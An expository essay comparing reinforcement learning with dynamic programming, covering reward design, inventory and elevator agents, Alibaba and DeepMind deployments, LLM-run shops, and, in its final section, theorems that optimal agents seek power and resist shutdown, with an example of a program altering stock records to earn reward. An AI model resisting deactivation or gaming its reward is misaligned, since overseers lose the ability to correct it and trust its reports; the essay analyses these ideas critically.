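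The rule leaves some freedom in where to draw the boundary. Suppose the shop's shelf sensor reports only "empty" or "not empty". An analyst can count this simplification as part of the environment. The program then sees everything the environment shows it, but the reports no longer have the Markov property, since shelves with one unit and with two both read "not empty" but lead to different futures. Or she can count it as part of the agent. The environment is then a proper MDP with three states, but the agent's table is too small to hold a separate value for each. The program makes the same updates either way. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) shows that many algorithms behave identically wherever the boundary goes, while many proofs about them rely on assumptions that hold only for some choices of boundary.

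Morse and Kimball cared about who had the authority to decide. The boundary rule puts the manager in the environment, along with the weather, because the program can't change either at will. The diagram has no separate place for someone with the right to overrule the agent. It also assumes that the agent is separate from its environment and that the environment's rules stay fixed.

### Goals as a single number

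Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number received over time. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan list it as one of three assumptions they think the field has taken for granted. They report that Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out in 2023 exactly what the hypothesis requires. A reward that depends only on the present step can represent a set of preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms, four of which come from the standard theory of expected utility.

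Completeness, one of the four axioms, requires a preference or a tie between any two outcomes. Abel and colleagues doubt that people can always rank a walk on the beach against breakfast, or happiness against justice. Independence requires that mixing each of two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them.

The shop's manager can break independence without being unreasonable. Suppose she again wants to serve at least 95 percent of demand as cheaply as possible. She prefers topping up every week, at a cost of 4.00, to ordering only when the shelf is empty, which is cheaper but misses her target. If a coin toss at the start of each year picks one of the two rules, she meets the target on average at a cost of 3.25, so she prefers the toss to topping up every week. Independence rules that out, because someone who prefers topping up should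 also prefer it to any gamble between the two.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) makes the same argument about animals that must gather food while keeping risk within a survival limit. The best policy for such a goal may have to be random, but every reward function has a best policy that isn't random. A designer who can only set a price on lost sales therefore can't ensure that the program picks the mixture that meets the manager's target. At one price, all mixtures of the two rules are equally good. At any other price, the program will either miss her target or overshoot it at an extra cost of 0.75 a week.

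Operations researchers could already handle such limits with a linear program, so they did not need a claim as strong as the reward hypothesis. An analyst could write "at least 95 percent" as a separate constraint, while a designer who accepts the hypothesis has to make it part of the reward.

### The designer's goal and the agent's reward

Even when a goal fits into one number, that number may not be the best reward for a learning program. Singh, Lewis and Barto tested this in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), using simulated animals in a grid of 36 squares divided into four rooms. Food was always available in one corner and water in another, and the corners varied from one life to the next. An animal scored a point for each step when it wasn't hungry. Drinking scored nothing, but a thirsty animal couldn't eat, and after a drink it became thirsty again with probability 0.1 per step.

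The animals learned by Q-learning over lives of 75,000 steps. The researchers compared the average scores produced by 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. Rewarding animals only for not being hungry, which the score measured, worked very poorly. Many reward functions that also penalized thirst beat every one that ignored it.

| Condition | Reward in the best function |
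|---|---|
| hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

The best penalty for being thirsty while hungry was 0.04, the difference between the first two rows. Some other reward functions kept the animals free of thirst far more of the time but led to lower scores.

Q-learning would eventually find the best policy even if the reward simply copied the score, so the thirst penalty presumably helps by speeding up learning within a short life. Howard's solver did not need this help, because given correct numbers it finds the best policy however indirect the route to the profit. Singh and colleagues wrote about evolution, with reproductive success as the score, but an engineer can also train a program with a reward that differs from the score used to judge it, and sometimes should.

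In the shop, a designer might add a penalty for every week that begins with an empty shelf, so that the program learns more quickly to reorder. A penalty of 3 does not change the best policy, but a penalty of 4 changes it to topping up every week, which costs the shop 0.70 a week more than necessary. The designer needs a model to calculate that the change happens at 3.5.

### Actor and critic

The jobs that reinforcement learning calls actor and critic can be assigned in different ways. In Rust's account of how firms get advice from dynamic programming, the actor is the decision-maker and the critic is an outside adviser. The critic must find out what problem the actor faces. The critic can estimate the firm's current decision rule from its records and work out demand and costs, then solve the problem and simulate how much better the computed policy would do. If the simulations look good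 enough, the actor is more likely to follow the advice. Rust compares such recommendations to defaults or suggestions "that can be ignored".

As Rust acknowledges, the term has a narrower meaning in reinforcement learning. Rawat defines an actor-critic method as one that keeps a policy, the actor, and a value estimate, the critic, and updates them together. The pole-balancer worked this way. In Howard's practice, the analyst did both jobs. The actor therefore does one half of the analyst's calculation, and nothing in the program corresponds to the manager. The actor can't ignore the critic's numbers, because the program uses them to update it.

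Singh and colleagues add that the field also uses "critic" for whatever produces the reward. That critic is in the environment, and they warn readers not to confuse it with the adaptive critic inside the agent. In the shop, the critic in the environment would be the manager, or the accounting software she set up.

Rust needed two parties to describe how firms use dynamic programming, and he found the field's names for two parts of one algorithm convenient. He wrote more than thirty years after the pole-balancer, so his usage isn't evidence that the words first meant manager and adviser and later narrowed in meaning.

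### The case that only the words changed

Many specialists would regard most of these differences as matters of vocabulary. Bertsekas (2018), in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, includes a glossary for readers who know only one of the two languages:

| Reinforcement learning | Dynamic programming and control |
|---|---|
| agent | controller or decision maker |
| environment | system |
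| action | control |
| reward of a stage | the opposite of its cost |
| planning | solving a problem with a known model |
| learning | solving a problem without a model |
| self-play | solving a problem by policy iteration |

On this view, the program that taught itself to play Go used the same method Howard applied to the toymaker's problem, but on a far larger problem and with an approximate value function. Bertsekas attributes the success of AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go, to a skillful combination of known ideas and great computing power.

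Warren Powell is an operations researcher who has spent years trying to unify the fields that study sequential decision problems. In *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs*, he treats action, control and decision as different notations for the same variable. His web page *The communities of sequential decision problems* describes reinforcement learning, optimal control and several branches of operations research as communities that work on one class of problem, and Sutton and Barto's early methods as techniques for approximating Bellman's equation. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) similarly holds that reinforcement learning and control both design a controller, or policy, that drives a system toward a goal.

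Rawat argues that when an agent learns a table of action values, it is using noisy samples to solve an equation, and that in many applications the algorithm is a numerical method with no humanlike learning involved.

Howard's toymaker and baseball coach were already decision-makers, and Feinberg and Shwartz's definition has an unnamed one. Machines also carried out computed policies long before anyone called them agents. Klein describes how statisticians in the Second World War worked out in advance the rules for inspecting ordnance and issued them as charts, tables or gear settings for an adding machine. At RAND, Bellman and his coauthors advised the military on spare parts and on guided missiles, which follow their control rules without a clerk to carry them out.

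The argument is right about the equations. It also shows that if the shop's manager connected the table directly to the supplier, she would lose the clerk's veto, whatever she called the computer. Most of the differences in authority come from arrangements like this, and none come from the word "agent".

But the glossary's first line treats "controller or decision maker" as one thing, and in a firm the controller may be a computer and the decision maker a person. Puterman and Chan keep to "decision maker" throughout their chapter of examples, and in the inventory model they call her the inventory manager. They first tell the analyst to describe what the decision maker wishes to achieve. Later they advise that, where money doesn't settle the rewards, the analyst may derive them "in consultation with the decision maker". If "agent" replaces "decision maker" in that chapter, the formulas still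 work but this advice doesn't, because a Q-learning program has no aims until somebody supplies them and so can't be consulted about its rewards.

Powell himself uses more than one agent when he has to separate what different parties know. For instance, he uses two agents to model problems with hidden information, such as controlling flu in a population.

### The policy or the learning rule

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan's main complaint is that reinforcement learning has no standard account of an agent. Researchers asked for a mathematical model of an environment can readily name the MDP. Asked for a model of an agent, they might name Q-learning, but the three argue that Q-learning is only one example of what could go on inside an agent. In most of the field's theory, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan write, the agent is "essentially the means to deliver a solution to an MDP". They call this habit the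 environment spotlight.

Besides the reward hypothesis and the focus on modeling environments rather than agents, "Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning" criticizes the assumption that learning ends when the agent has found a solution. MDPs encourage this assumption because an agent can stop learning once it finds the best fixed policy. The paper favors studying agents that keep adapting.

Authors who define the agent disagree about what it is. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) characterizes an agent by its policy. By that definition the computer with the fixed table is an agent, and perhaps the clerk's sheet of paper is too. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), which concerns systems of several learning agents, defines the agent as the learning entity that acts in the environment, and specifying an agent includes specifying its learning algorithm. *Stochastic Approximation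 with Markov Noise* (2020) follows the textbook in calling the agent the learner and decision-maker, whose policy changes with experience.

The choice affects how we should expect the agent to behave. Suppose the shop's supplier cuts the delivery charge from 4 to 1. The best policy is now to top up every week, which costs 1.75, compared with 1.95 for ordering only when the shelf is empty. If the agent is the policy, it will go on ordering two units when the shelf is empty. If the agent is the policy together with a learning rule, and it still experiments, it will eventually switch. A manager who tests the program for a year before the price cut will see much the same orders from either kind of agent, so she needs to know which one she has.

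The learning rule can't be the whole agent either. Copies of one Q-learning program can end up with different tables, so predicting next Monday's order requires both the rule and the current table. While the program is still learning, it is probably most useful to treat the two together as the agent. Once learning stops, the policy is enough.

Later work by some of the same researchers suggests that no definition will settle every case. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal and argues that any measurement of it depends on a chosen frame of reference. The paper starts from the old puzzle of whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot is an agent. The military's two-bin stock system, which keeps the stock within limits, is a similar case. Whether it steers the stock level depends on where one draws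 its boundary, since the bins can't do so without the reorder form and the storekeeper.

Hamidi and Deacon think that the reward hypothesis is the closest thing the field has to a theory of the agent, because people usually understand agency through an agent's goals. They reject it for living things. An organism has to keep its temperature, water and acidity within limits, and each limit is a condition to satisfy, like the manager's 95 percent. This returns to the idea of balance that Klopf wanted to replace. They trace the limits back to evolution and then to the physical conditions that made life possible. Their argument concerns organisms, and an ordering program has no such history, since the manager or the designer sets its limits.

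### Economists and their optimizing firms

Economists had already used Bellman's mathematics to describe decision-makers as optimizers. In Klein's account, economists before the war mostly explained how markets reach efficient results. The military had to allocate scarce resources without market prices, so it needed people to work out what it ought to do, and that need shaped dynamic programming. Economists later applied Bellman's methods to households, firms and whole economies.

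Many economists went back to explaining decisions. Rust observes that they use dynamic programming mainly as an academic modeling tool and have contributed less than engineers and operations researchers to improving real decisions. He blames the assumption that people and firms already behave as if they had solved their own problems. If they did, he points out, they would not need anyone to critique their decisions.

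The adviser disappears in reinforcement learning too, but for a different reason. The economist assumes that the firm already optimizes, while the engineer builds a program to do the optimizing. The economist's assumption may be false, and Rust thinks it often is. He cites Herbert Simon, who argued that people and organizations settle for rules that are good enough. Hamidi and Deacon also cite Simon when they argue against describing organisms as maximizers. The engineer claims only that the program is designed to optimize, and it may still fall short because it has had too little experience or has too small a table.

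In either case, it is also hard to infer goals from decisions alone. Rust and others have shown that, without strong assumptions, infinitely many combinations of goals, beliefs and discount factors can account for the same behavior. In the shop, a wide range of costs for a lost sale leads to the same table, so an observer of the orders can't tell how much the manager cares about disappointed customers. With a program, somebody can look up the figure in the designer's code, but nobody could do that with Harold Zurcher.

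## Learning programs on inventory, maintenance and queueing problems

In the 1990s, researchers applied learning programs to elevator, inventory and maintenance problems. The programs were called agents, but they ran only in simulators, whose builders also determined how much the programs had to decide. Two decades later, large retailers let such programs place real orders.

### One agent per elevator

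A bank of elevators is a queueing problem with several servers and a separate line on every floor. Crites and Barto, in *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a ten-story building with four cars during the afternoon rush, when most people want to reach the lobby. Just the lit buttons and the rough position and direction of each car give the model about $3\times10^{22}$ states, too many to compute a table with an entry for each.

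Each car had its own Q-learning agent, with a neural network in place of the table. All four agents received the same penalty, the sum of the squared waiting times of everyone in the building, so an agent could be penalized for another car's mistake. Squaring makes one long wait worse than several short ones that add up to the same time.

The rules left the agents only one choice, whether to stop at the next floor or go past it. A car could not pass a floor where a passenger wanted to get off, or turn around before it had served every button pressed inside it for its present direction. Crites and Barto added three more rules, one of which kept a car from stopping to pick up passengers at a floor where another car had already stopped.

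The agents trained for 60,000 simulated hours, nearly seven years of elevator traffic, which took four days of computing.

| Controller | Average wait (seconds) | Average wait plus ride | Waits over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector rule, similar to many real systems | 21.4 | 47.7 | 1.12% |
| Search for the fastest way to empty the building, queue lengths estimated | 15.8 | 47.7 | 0.12% |
| The same search, queue lengths known | 15.1 | 47.1 | 0.25% |
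| Q-learning, one network per car | 14.7 | 41.7 | 0.07% |

The agents cut the average wait by almost a third compared with the sector rule, but by only 0.4 seconds compared with the best search. That search used queue lengths that a real elevator can't observe, and Crites and Barto thought it would be hard to run in real time, so the comparison somewhat understates the agents' advantage. When Crites and Barto added some passengers going up, though the agents had trained without any, the agents still had the shortest average wait. But 1.4 percent of the agents' passengers waited more than a minute, compared with 0.5 percent under one of the other search methods.

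No building ran on these agents, so the question of who could overrule them never came up.

### A warehouse and ten stores

*A Neuro-Dynamic Programming Approach to Retailer Inventory Management* (Van Roy, Bertsekas and colleagues, 1997) tested learning methods on a warehouse that supplies several stores. It used a good baseline, in which the warehouse and the stores order enough each day to bring their stock, including goods on the way, up to fixed levels. The researchers chose one level for the warehouse and one shared by all stores, simulating every combination to find the best pair.

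The researchers began with one warehouse and one store, where the learning programs at first did much worse than the baseline rule. An approximate form of Howard's policy iteration started from that rule and produced a much worse policy in the next round. Howard's guarantee that each round improves the policy holds only when the values are exact. Temporal-difference learning did no better until they added a small random amount to every order so that the program explored. Its average cost was then 52.6, compared with 51.7 for the rule.

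The programs did better on harder problems. With ten stores and longer delays, the state has 33 variables in one case and 46 in another:

| Case | Best fixed levels | Learned policy | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 variables | 1302 | 1179 | 9.4 percent |
| 46 variables | 1449 | 1318 | 9.0 percent |

Much of this still depended on an analyst. The program estimated the value of a state as a weighted sum of quantities the researchers had chosen, such as total stock in the stores. A neural network given the same quantities did slightly worse, at 1209 in the first case. Learning was also unstable or very slow until someone noticed that one quantity took far larger values than expected and rescaled it by hand.

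The program's rule had the same form as the baseline it beat. Each day the program chose a warehouse order and a single target level for the stores, then used the baseline's procedure to turn that target into orders. It did better because it changed the target from day to day, much as Hall and Rust's marks move with the price of steel. Van Roy and colleagues wrote that they had made little effort to match a real retailer, so the 9 percent is a saving in their model.

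### Maintenance and a weak opponent

Maintenance jobs take varying amounts of time, which Q-learning in its basic form ignores. Das, Gosavi and colleagues (1999), in *Solving Semi-Markov Decision Problems Using Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, used a method called SMART that handles this. It keeps a running estimate $\rho$ of the reward per hour. After an action that takes $\tau$ hours, earns $r$ and leads to state $z$, it moves the action's value toward

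$$r-\rho\,\tau+\max_b R(z,b)$$

where $R(z,b)$ is the current value of action $b$ in state $z$. The term $\rho\tau$ charges each action for the time it uses. In van der Wal's example, where one action earns 3 in three hours and another earns 2 in one, an estimate of 2 an hour gives the slow action a net reward of −3 and the fast one a net reward of 0. This is the gain equation turned into a learning rule.

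Das and colleagues applied SMART to preventive maintenance in a factory that also holds stock, and compared its results with those of a theoretical model. *Optimizing Production Manufacturing using Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan and Theocharous, 1998) compares SMART with kanban on a line of three unreliable machines, simulated with a commercial package. Both methods met about 98 percent of demand, but SMART did so with 14 to 21 percent less stock. The machines also broke down far less often under SMART, 843 times against 2,878 at the lowest level of demand and 2,992 against 8,980 at the highest.

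The gap in breakdowns is less impressive given that kanban only sets when machines produce and includes no maintenance. Each repair in the simulation cost as much as a hundred sales brought in, so almost any sensible maintenance schedule would have done better than kanban alone. A fair comparison would use kanban combined with a control limit of the kind Derman studied. Mahadevan and Theocharous called their results preliminary and planned to test SMART against other production rules.

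### Replaying past sales

Rust's catch-22 is that building a realistic simulator takes the knowledge a learning program was supposed to do without. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at Amazon, offers a partial way around this for inventory. It assumes that a retailer's orders don't affect demand, competitors' prices or delivery times. If twelve people wanted a product in a given week, twelve would have wanted it however many units the retailer had ordered. The program can therefore replay the recorded weeks with a different ordering policy and work out what the retailer's stock and profit would have been.

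This wouldn't have worked for Sears, because mailing a catalog changes what the customer does next. It works for stock only if the records show demand, but most show sales. Suppose the shop with room for two units starts empty, and customers ask for 1, 2, 0 and 1 units in four successive weeks. If the manager orders two units only when the shelf is empty, she loses a sale in the second week, and her records show sales of 1, 1, 0 and 1.

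| Total cost over four weeks | Order two when empty | Top up every week |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying true demand | 20 | 16 |
| Replaying recorded sales | 12 | 17 |

A program that replayed the sales records would conclude that her habit of waiting is better, because the records omit the customer she lost. Waiting is cheaper over the long run, but four weeks of perfect records would lead the program to wrongly conclude the opposite. An online retailer can partly correct its records, because it knows how many people viewed a product's page while the product was out of stock. Madeka and colleagues estimated the missing demand from those page views.

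Madeka and colleagues then trained a neural network on the corrected history. Because the simulator is simple arithmetic on stock, a computer can calculate how a small change in the network's weights would alter the total profit, and adjust all the weights at once. They report that this method beat standard reinforcement learning and a textbook ordering formula in simulation and in real use.

A later study, *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023), has the stronger evidence. It reports three controlled trials at a large online retailer that compared the learned policy with the retailer's existing ordering policy. Each trial covered thousands of products for several months.

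| Change compared with the existing policy | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | no significant change | +3.5% | +2.7% |
| Stock held | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Quantity ordered | +31.1% | −7.2% | no significant change |

The policy in the first trial ordered nearly a third more but earned nothing extra. The other two trials tested a policy trained with a more general model of how deliveries arrive. When the researchers replayed the first trial in the newer simulator, it correctly estimated the effect on stock. Better modeling of deliveries, which can't be done from replayed sales alone, therefore probably explains much of the improvement.

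The existing policy was itself an order-up-to rule, so the learning program took over from a formula rather than from a buyer.

### Alibaba's million decisions

The largest deployment with published details is at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that since October 2025 a single learned policy has managed replenishment for all the products Alibaba itself sells on its Tmall site. The policy covers more than 100,000 products in about 20 warehouses, or over a million combinations of product and warehouse.

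The network doesn't choose an order directly. It produces five weights $w_1,\dots,w_5$, which the system applies to five numbers $f_1,\dots,f_5$: recent sales, longer-run sales, a short-term forecast, a long-term forecast and a constant. The order is

$$\max\{\,w_1f_1+\dots+w_5f_5-\text{stock on hand and on order},\;0\,\}$$

The weighted sum is a target stock level. If it is 500 units and 320 are in the warehouse or on the way, the system orders 180. This is the rule with two marks when there is no fixed charge and the marks are equal, except that the target varies with up to 190 facts about the product, the supplier and the season.

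The network could in principle learn to undo this formula, so the formula does not limit what it can learn. But in tests on past data, the same learning method did much worse without the formula, leaving products out of stock on 10 more days in every hundred and holding each unit about six days longer. Each version had ten tuning runs, and each run took a day.

Alibaba rewards its program for reducing a weighted combination of the share of days that end with an empty shelf and the average time a unit stays in stock, so it also avoids putting a price on a lost sale. In the published tests, the weights treated a reduction of one percentage point in the first measure as equal to a reduction of about two days in the second. People at the company set service and turnover goals in its operating system, which converts them into the weights, and the program decides how many units to buy.

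Xie and colleagues give three pieces of evidence from real use. In July 2024 Alibaba tried the policy on 10 percent of its imported products. Compared with the other 90 percent, their stockout rate fell by 0.83 percent and their time in stock by 9.5 days. But the company had picked products with bad inventory problems, and products chosen at their worst tend to improve anyway. After a much wider rollout in April 2025, Alibaba simulated what its previous system would have done that month under the actual delivery delays. Compared with that simulation, the new policy cut time in stock by one day for imported products and two for domestic ones, with no noticeable change in stockouts. This evidence is the most credible of the three, although it depends on the company's own simulation. Time in stock for imported products was also 20 percent lower in July and August 2025 than a year earlier, but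 this comparison doesn't control for anything else that changed.

Alibaba estimates that the April improvement saves 13.3 million yuan a year in the cost of capital, on stock worth about 5 billion.

Xie and colleagues mention no buyer who approves or changes the orders. The program doesn't learn while it buys, though. Alibaba trains it offline on the last 90 days of records, then uses the resulting policy and aims to retrain about every six weeks. Between retrainings it resembles the shop computer with a fixed table. Analysts still have work to do, but the work has changed. An earlier learning system at Alibaba needed separate models for different groups of products and a dedicated team of scientists, while the conventional forecasting system needed engineers and one or two scientists.

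### Simple rules as competitors

Alibaba's formula is one of several attempts to build old results into new programs. In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025), another Amazon team, Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, uses known properties of optimal policies to train programs for problems such as stocking perishable goods and products with two suppliers.

The reason is that learning programs have had trouble beating the old rules without such help. Rawat summarizes earlier tests in which deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, matched strong inventory rules only after expensive tuning and often lost to specialized policies. Xie and colleagues ran tests with artificial demand, for which they could calculate the best policy. In the simplest test, demand follows the same distribution every day, and the best rule is to stock enough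 to cover demand 90 percent of the time. A network trained by Amazon's approach on about 130 days of data from five products had costs 8 percent higher than that rule. With twenty products, the gap fell below 2 percent. The comparison favored the rule because it used the true distribution of demand, which no retailer knows.

Queueing leaves learning programs more room to improve on existing rules, because the best policy for a network of queues is usually unknown. In *Queueing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Jim Dai and Mark Gluzman trained policies that beat the published rules on simulated networks in light and heavy traffic, and came close to the best policy where they could compute it. Their simulator used known arrival and service rates, so their result, like Krishnan's, is a better solution to a known model.

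### Locomotives and cooling plants

Warren Powell and his colleagues went furthest in making a simulator resemble the real operation. *Locomotive Planning at Norfolk Southern* (2014) describes a system for the American freight railroad that repeatedly simulates the assignment of locomotives to trains. Each pass improves the system's estimates of a locomotive's value by type, place and time, and the next pass uses those estimates to choose assignments. The analysts spent years adjusting the simulator until its behavior matched the railroad's history. If it had ignored a constraint that dispatchers work under, it could have found a cheaper plan, but the company could not have used that plan to work out how many locomotives it needed.

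The railroad used the system, like Howard's solver, as a planning tool. It learned, but in simulated time, and managers used it to answer questions about the fleet while dispatchers went on assigning locomotives.

In Google's data centers, a program that first advised operators later took direct control of cooling. Servers produce heat, and operators run pumps, chillers and cooling towers to remove it. In 2016 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, announced a system that recommended settings for this equipment. It had trained neural networks on past sensor readings to predict how efficiently a center would use energy, and other networks to check that a recommendation would keep temperature and pressure within limits. Operators decided whether to apply the recommendations. DeepMind reported that a live test used 40 percent less energy for cooling, equal to a 15 percent cut in the center's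 total energy overhead. The method was closer to forecasting followed by a search than to Q-learning, since the networks learned from the operators' past choices.

In 2018 DeepMind and Google announced that a successor to the recommendation system was controlling cooling directly. Operators had found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Every five minutes the new system reads thousands of sensors, predicts the effects of possible actions and picks the ones that should use the least energy within its safety limits. Average energy savings were about 30 percent, up from 12 percent when it started.

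The two announcements describe different periods and conditions, and the engineers had deliberately confined the new program to a narrower range of settings, so the lower figure doesn't mean that direct control worked worse. The program also discards actions whose effects it can't predict with confidence. The local control system checks every instruction against limits that the operators set. If the connection fails or the program breaks a rule, the plant returns to its ordinary automatic controls, and an operator can switch to them at any time.

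The program had much the same aim and made similar predictions, but its role had changed from that of the Sears table to that of Zalando's pricing algorithms.

### Language models as analysts and shopkeepers

Since 2025 researchers have also used large language models, which produce text and computer code in response to written instructions, both to build the model and to run the operation. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether a language model can read a textbook problem in words, write down its states, actions and transitions, and produce code that solves it. The program's answer is easy to check against the textbook's, but a manager with a new problem has no known answer to check against.

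Other tests have the language model place the orders itself, without a mathematical model of the problem. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs gave language models a simulated vending machine and 500 dollars. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with about 2,200 dollars on average, compared with about 840 for a person who tried the task once, but its worst run ended with less than the initial 500. In several runs a model assumed an order had arrived before it had, tried to fetch the missing goods and never recovered. One model concluded that the business had failed and tried to report the machine's daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

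Anthropic, the developer of Claude, then let a newer version run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. Claude chose products, set prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let employees, who were nearly all of its customers, talk it into discounts. The shop's net worth fell from about 1,000 dollars to less than 800. An order-up-to rule would not have prevented this, since few of the mistakes concerned how much to order.

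In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models largely stopped losing money. The company credited much of this to fixed procedures, such as making the program look up prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer. The program was still easy to persuade. It was ready to agree to buy onions at a price fixed months in advance until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law forbids such contracts.

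## What a theorem about optimal policies says about a real agent

The shop that Claude ran lost money because Claude accepted bad deals, but some researchers worry more about systems that would pursue their goals too well. Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell have each argued that a highly intelligent agent would tend to gather resources and resist shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. Critics replied that the argument attributes human ambitions to machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute using Markov decision processes (MDPs). The paper, presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2021, proves that in many MDPs the best policy for most reward functions keeps the agent's options open.

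### Three products and one empty bay

A manager who wants the highest long-run profit has one empty bay in her warehouse. On Monday she can sign a permanent contract to fill it with chairs, or she can leave it empty until Friday and then choose between tables and desks, also permanently. An analyst who knows nothing about the products might treat their weekly profits as independent draws from the same distribution. Each product is then equally likely to be the most profitable, and two of the three are available only if she waits, so waiting is best with probability two thirds.

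The analyst doesn't need independent draws to get this answer. Suppose he knows that the profits are 9, 7 and 5 but not which product earns which. Of the six ways to match profits to products, chairs earn 9 in two, and tables or desks do in the other four. These counts are the same for any three different profits.

Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" by taking a reward function, listing every way of reassigning its rewards among the states, and counting the versions that favor each action. Their proof pairs these versions. Whenever chairs are best, exchanging the profits of chairs and tables produces a version in which waiting is best, and no two versions have the same partner. Waiting is therefore best in at least as many versions as chairs are, and the versions in which desks are best give it the majority.

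They also define the power of a state, roughly as the reward per period that the best policy could earn from there on, averaged over many reward functions. If profits are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a bay committed to chairs has a power of 1/2. A bay held until Friday has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws.

Shutdown works the same way. Suppose a system could settle permanently in any of 100 states, one of which is "off". If the rewards are drawn independently, "off" is the best state in one case out of 100. Turner and colleagues prove a more general result for policies that maximize long-run average reward, and illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man. A player who runs into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state and can no longer reach thousands of other places to end up. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximizing average reward would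 generally stop their designers from deactivating them, if that were physically possible.

In the warehouse, the same mathematics produces a table with the line "Monday: hold the bay". Nobody thinks the table wants freedom of choice, or expects it to resist if the manager accepts a delivery of chairs anyway.

### What the count takes for granted

The count gives every reassignment of the rewards equal weight. But if the manager knows that chairs earn 9, tables 7 and desks 5, she should sign for chairs on Monday, and the four reassignments that favor waiting have no bearing on her decision. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that AI designers don't pick rewards at random and usually try to specify good ones, but add that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

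The answer also depends on how the analyst describes the outcomes. If the chairs come in red or blue, each move leads to two outcomes when the analyst gives each color its own reward and lets the manager choose the color later. The odds are then even, although nothing in the warehouse has changed. A prediction about a real system therefore depends on which differences between outcomes matter to its goal, and those can't be determined from the theorem.

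The result also depends on how much later rewards count. In the paper's model the waiting state has its own reward, so if only the next period counts, signing and waiting each lead to one state with one random reward and are equally likely to be best. Turner and colleagues also give an example in which moving to a more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions. Their results cover finite MDPs and exactly optimal policies, but they note that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in large problems.

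The system must also be able to reach the extra options. A program that orders stock can hold a bay open, but it can't affect its off switch if its only actions are order quantities. An agent with access to the company's servers has many more possible actions.

In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad asks how much such theorems bear on whether AI may soon threaten humanity's existence. He describes the underlying idea as a claim that many kinds of agents will find power useful for their goals and will therefore pursue it. The warehouse count supports the first part of that claim, since an open bay is useful for more of the possible profit figures than a full one. The second part requires an agent that acts on power's usefulness.

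### Decision-makers that don't optimize

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, drops the requirement that the policy be optimal. It requires only that changing the decision-maker's settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. Suppose head office sends a clerk a list of the three products, and he secures whichever comes first. He calculates nothing, but he holds the bay open for four of the six possible orderings. The result doesn't apply to a clerk who orders chairs whatever the list says, because he is not retargetable.

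This covers far more systems, including ones that settle for good enough. It also makes the conclusion less alarming, because these systems needn't want anything, just as a clerk needn't want anything to read the top line of a list. For a trained network, the setting that someone can change is the reward used in training. Whether the network's behavior follows that reward, as the clerk's follows the list, is an empirical question. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), makes the premise explicit, with a prediction that holds "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on".

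Turner soon stopped believing the premise. In May 2023 he added a note to his popular account of the theorem, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, saying that its narrow technical claims were correct but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

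Turner had argued in 2022 that reward shapes a trained system without necessarily becoming its goal. He was writing mainly about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network so that choices followed by high reward become more likely. The training algorithm uses the reward, but the network may never receive it as an input. If a warehouse program gets reward when its shelves are full, training strengthens whatever in the network led it to fill them, which could be a simple response to low stock.

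By Turner's definition, a program that optimized reward would reliably choose getting reward over doing the task when it couldn't do both. For example, it would alter the stock records rather than fill the shelves. If the records are always accurate in training, this program earns the same reward as one that would choose to fill the shelves, so the training doesn't favor either.

Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem might favor the opposite view if a real program could meet its conditions. If altering the records is one of a Q-learning program's actions, and the program tries every action infinitely often and meets the theorem's other conditions, its table will eventually contain the true value of altering them. Turner points out that no real system explores like that, since it would soon destroy itself. His argument still fits policy-gradient networks better than Q-learning, which picks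 actions by their estimated future reward.

Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had reached a similar view earlier. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected that studies of very advanced AI had borrowed an idealized model of human decision-makers. He argued that training a system with reinforcement learning doesn't make it a reward-seeking agent. Developers use reward to train a product, and the product may do one bounded job. Alibaba's ordering policy fits this description, since the reward matters only when the company retrains it.

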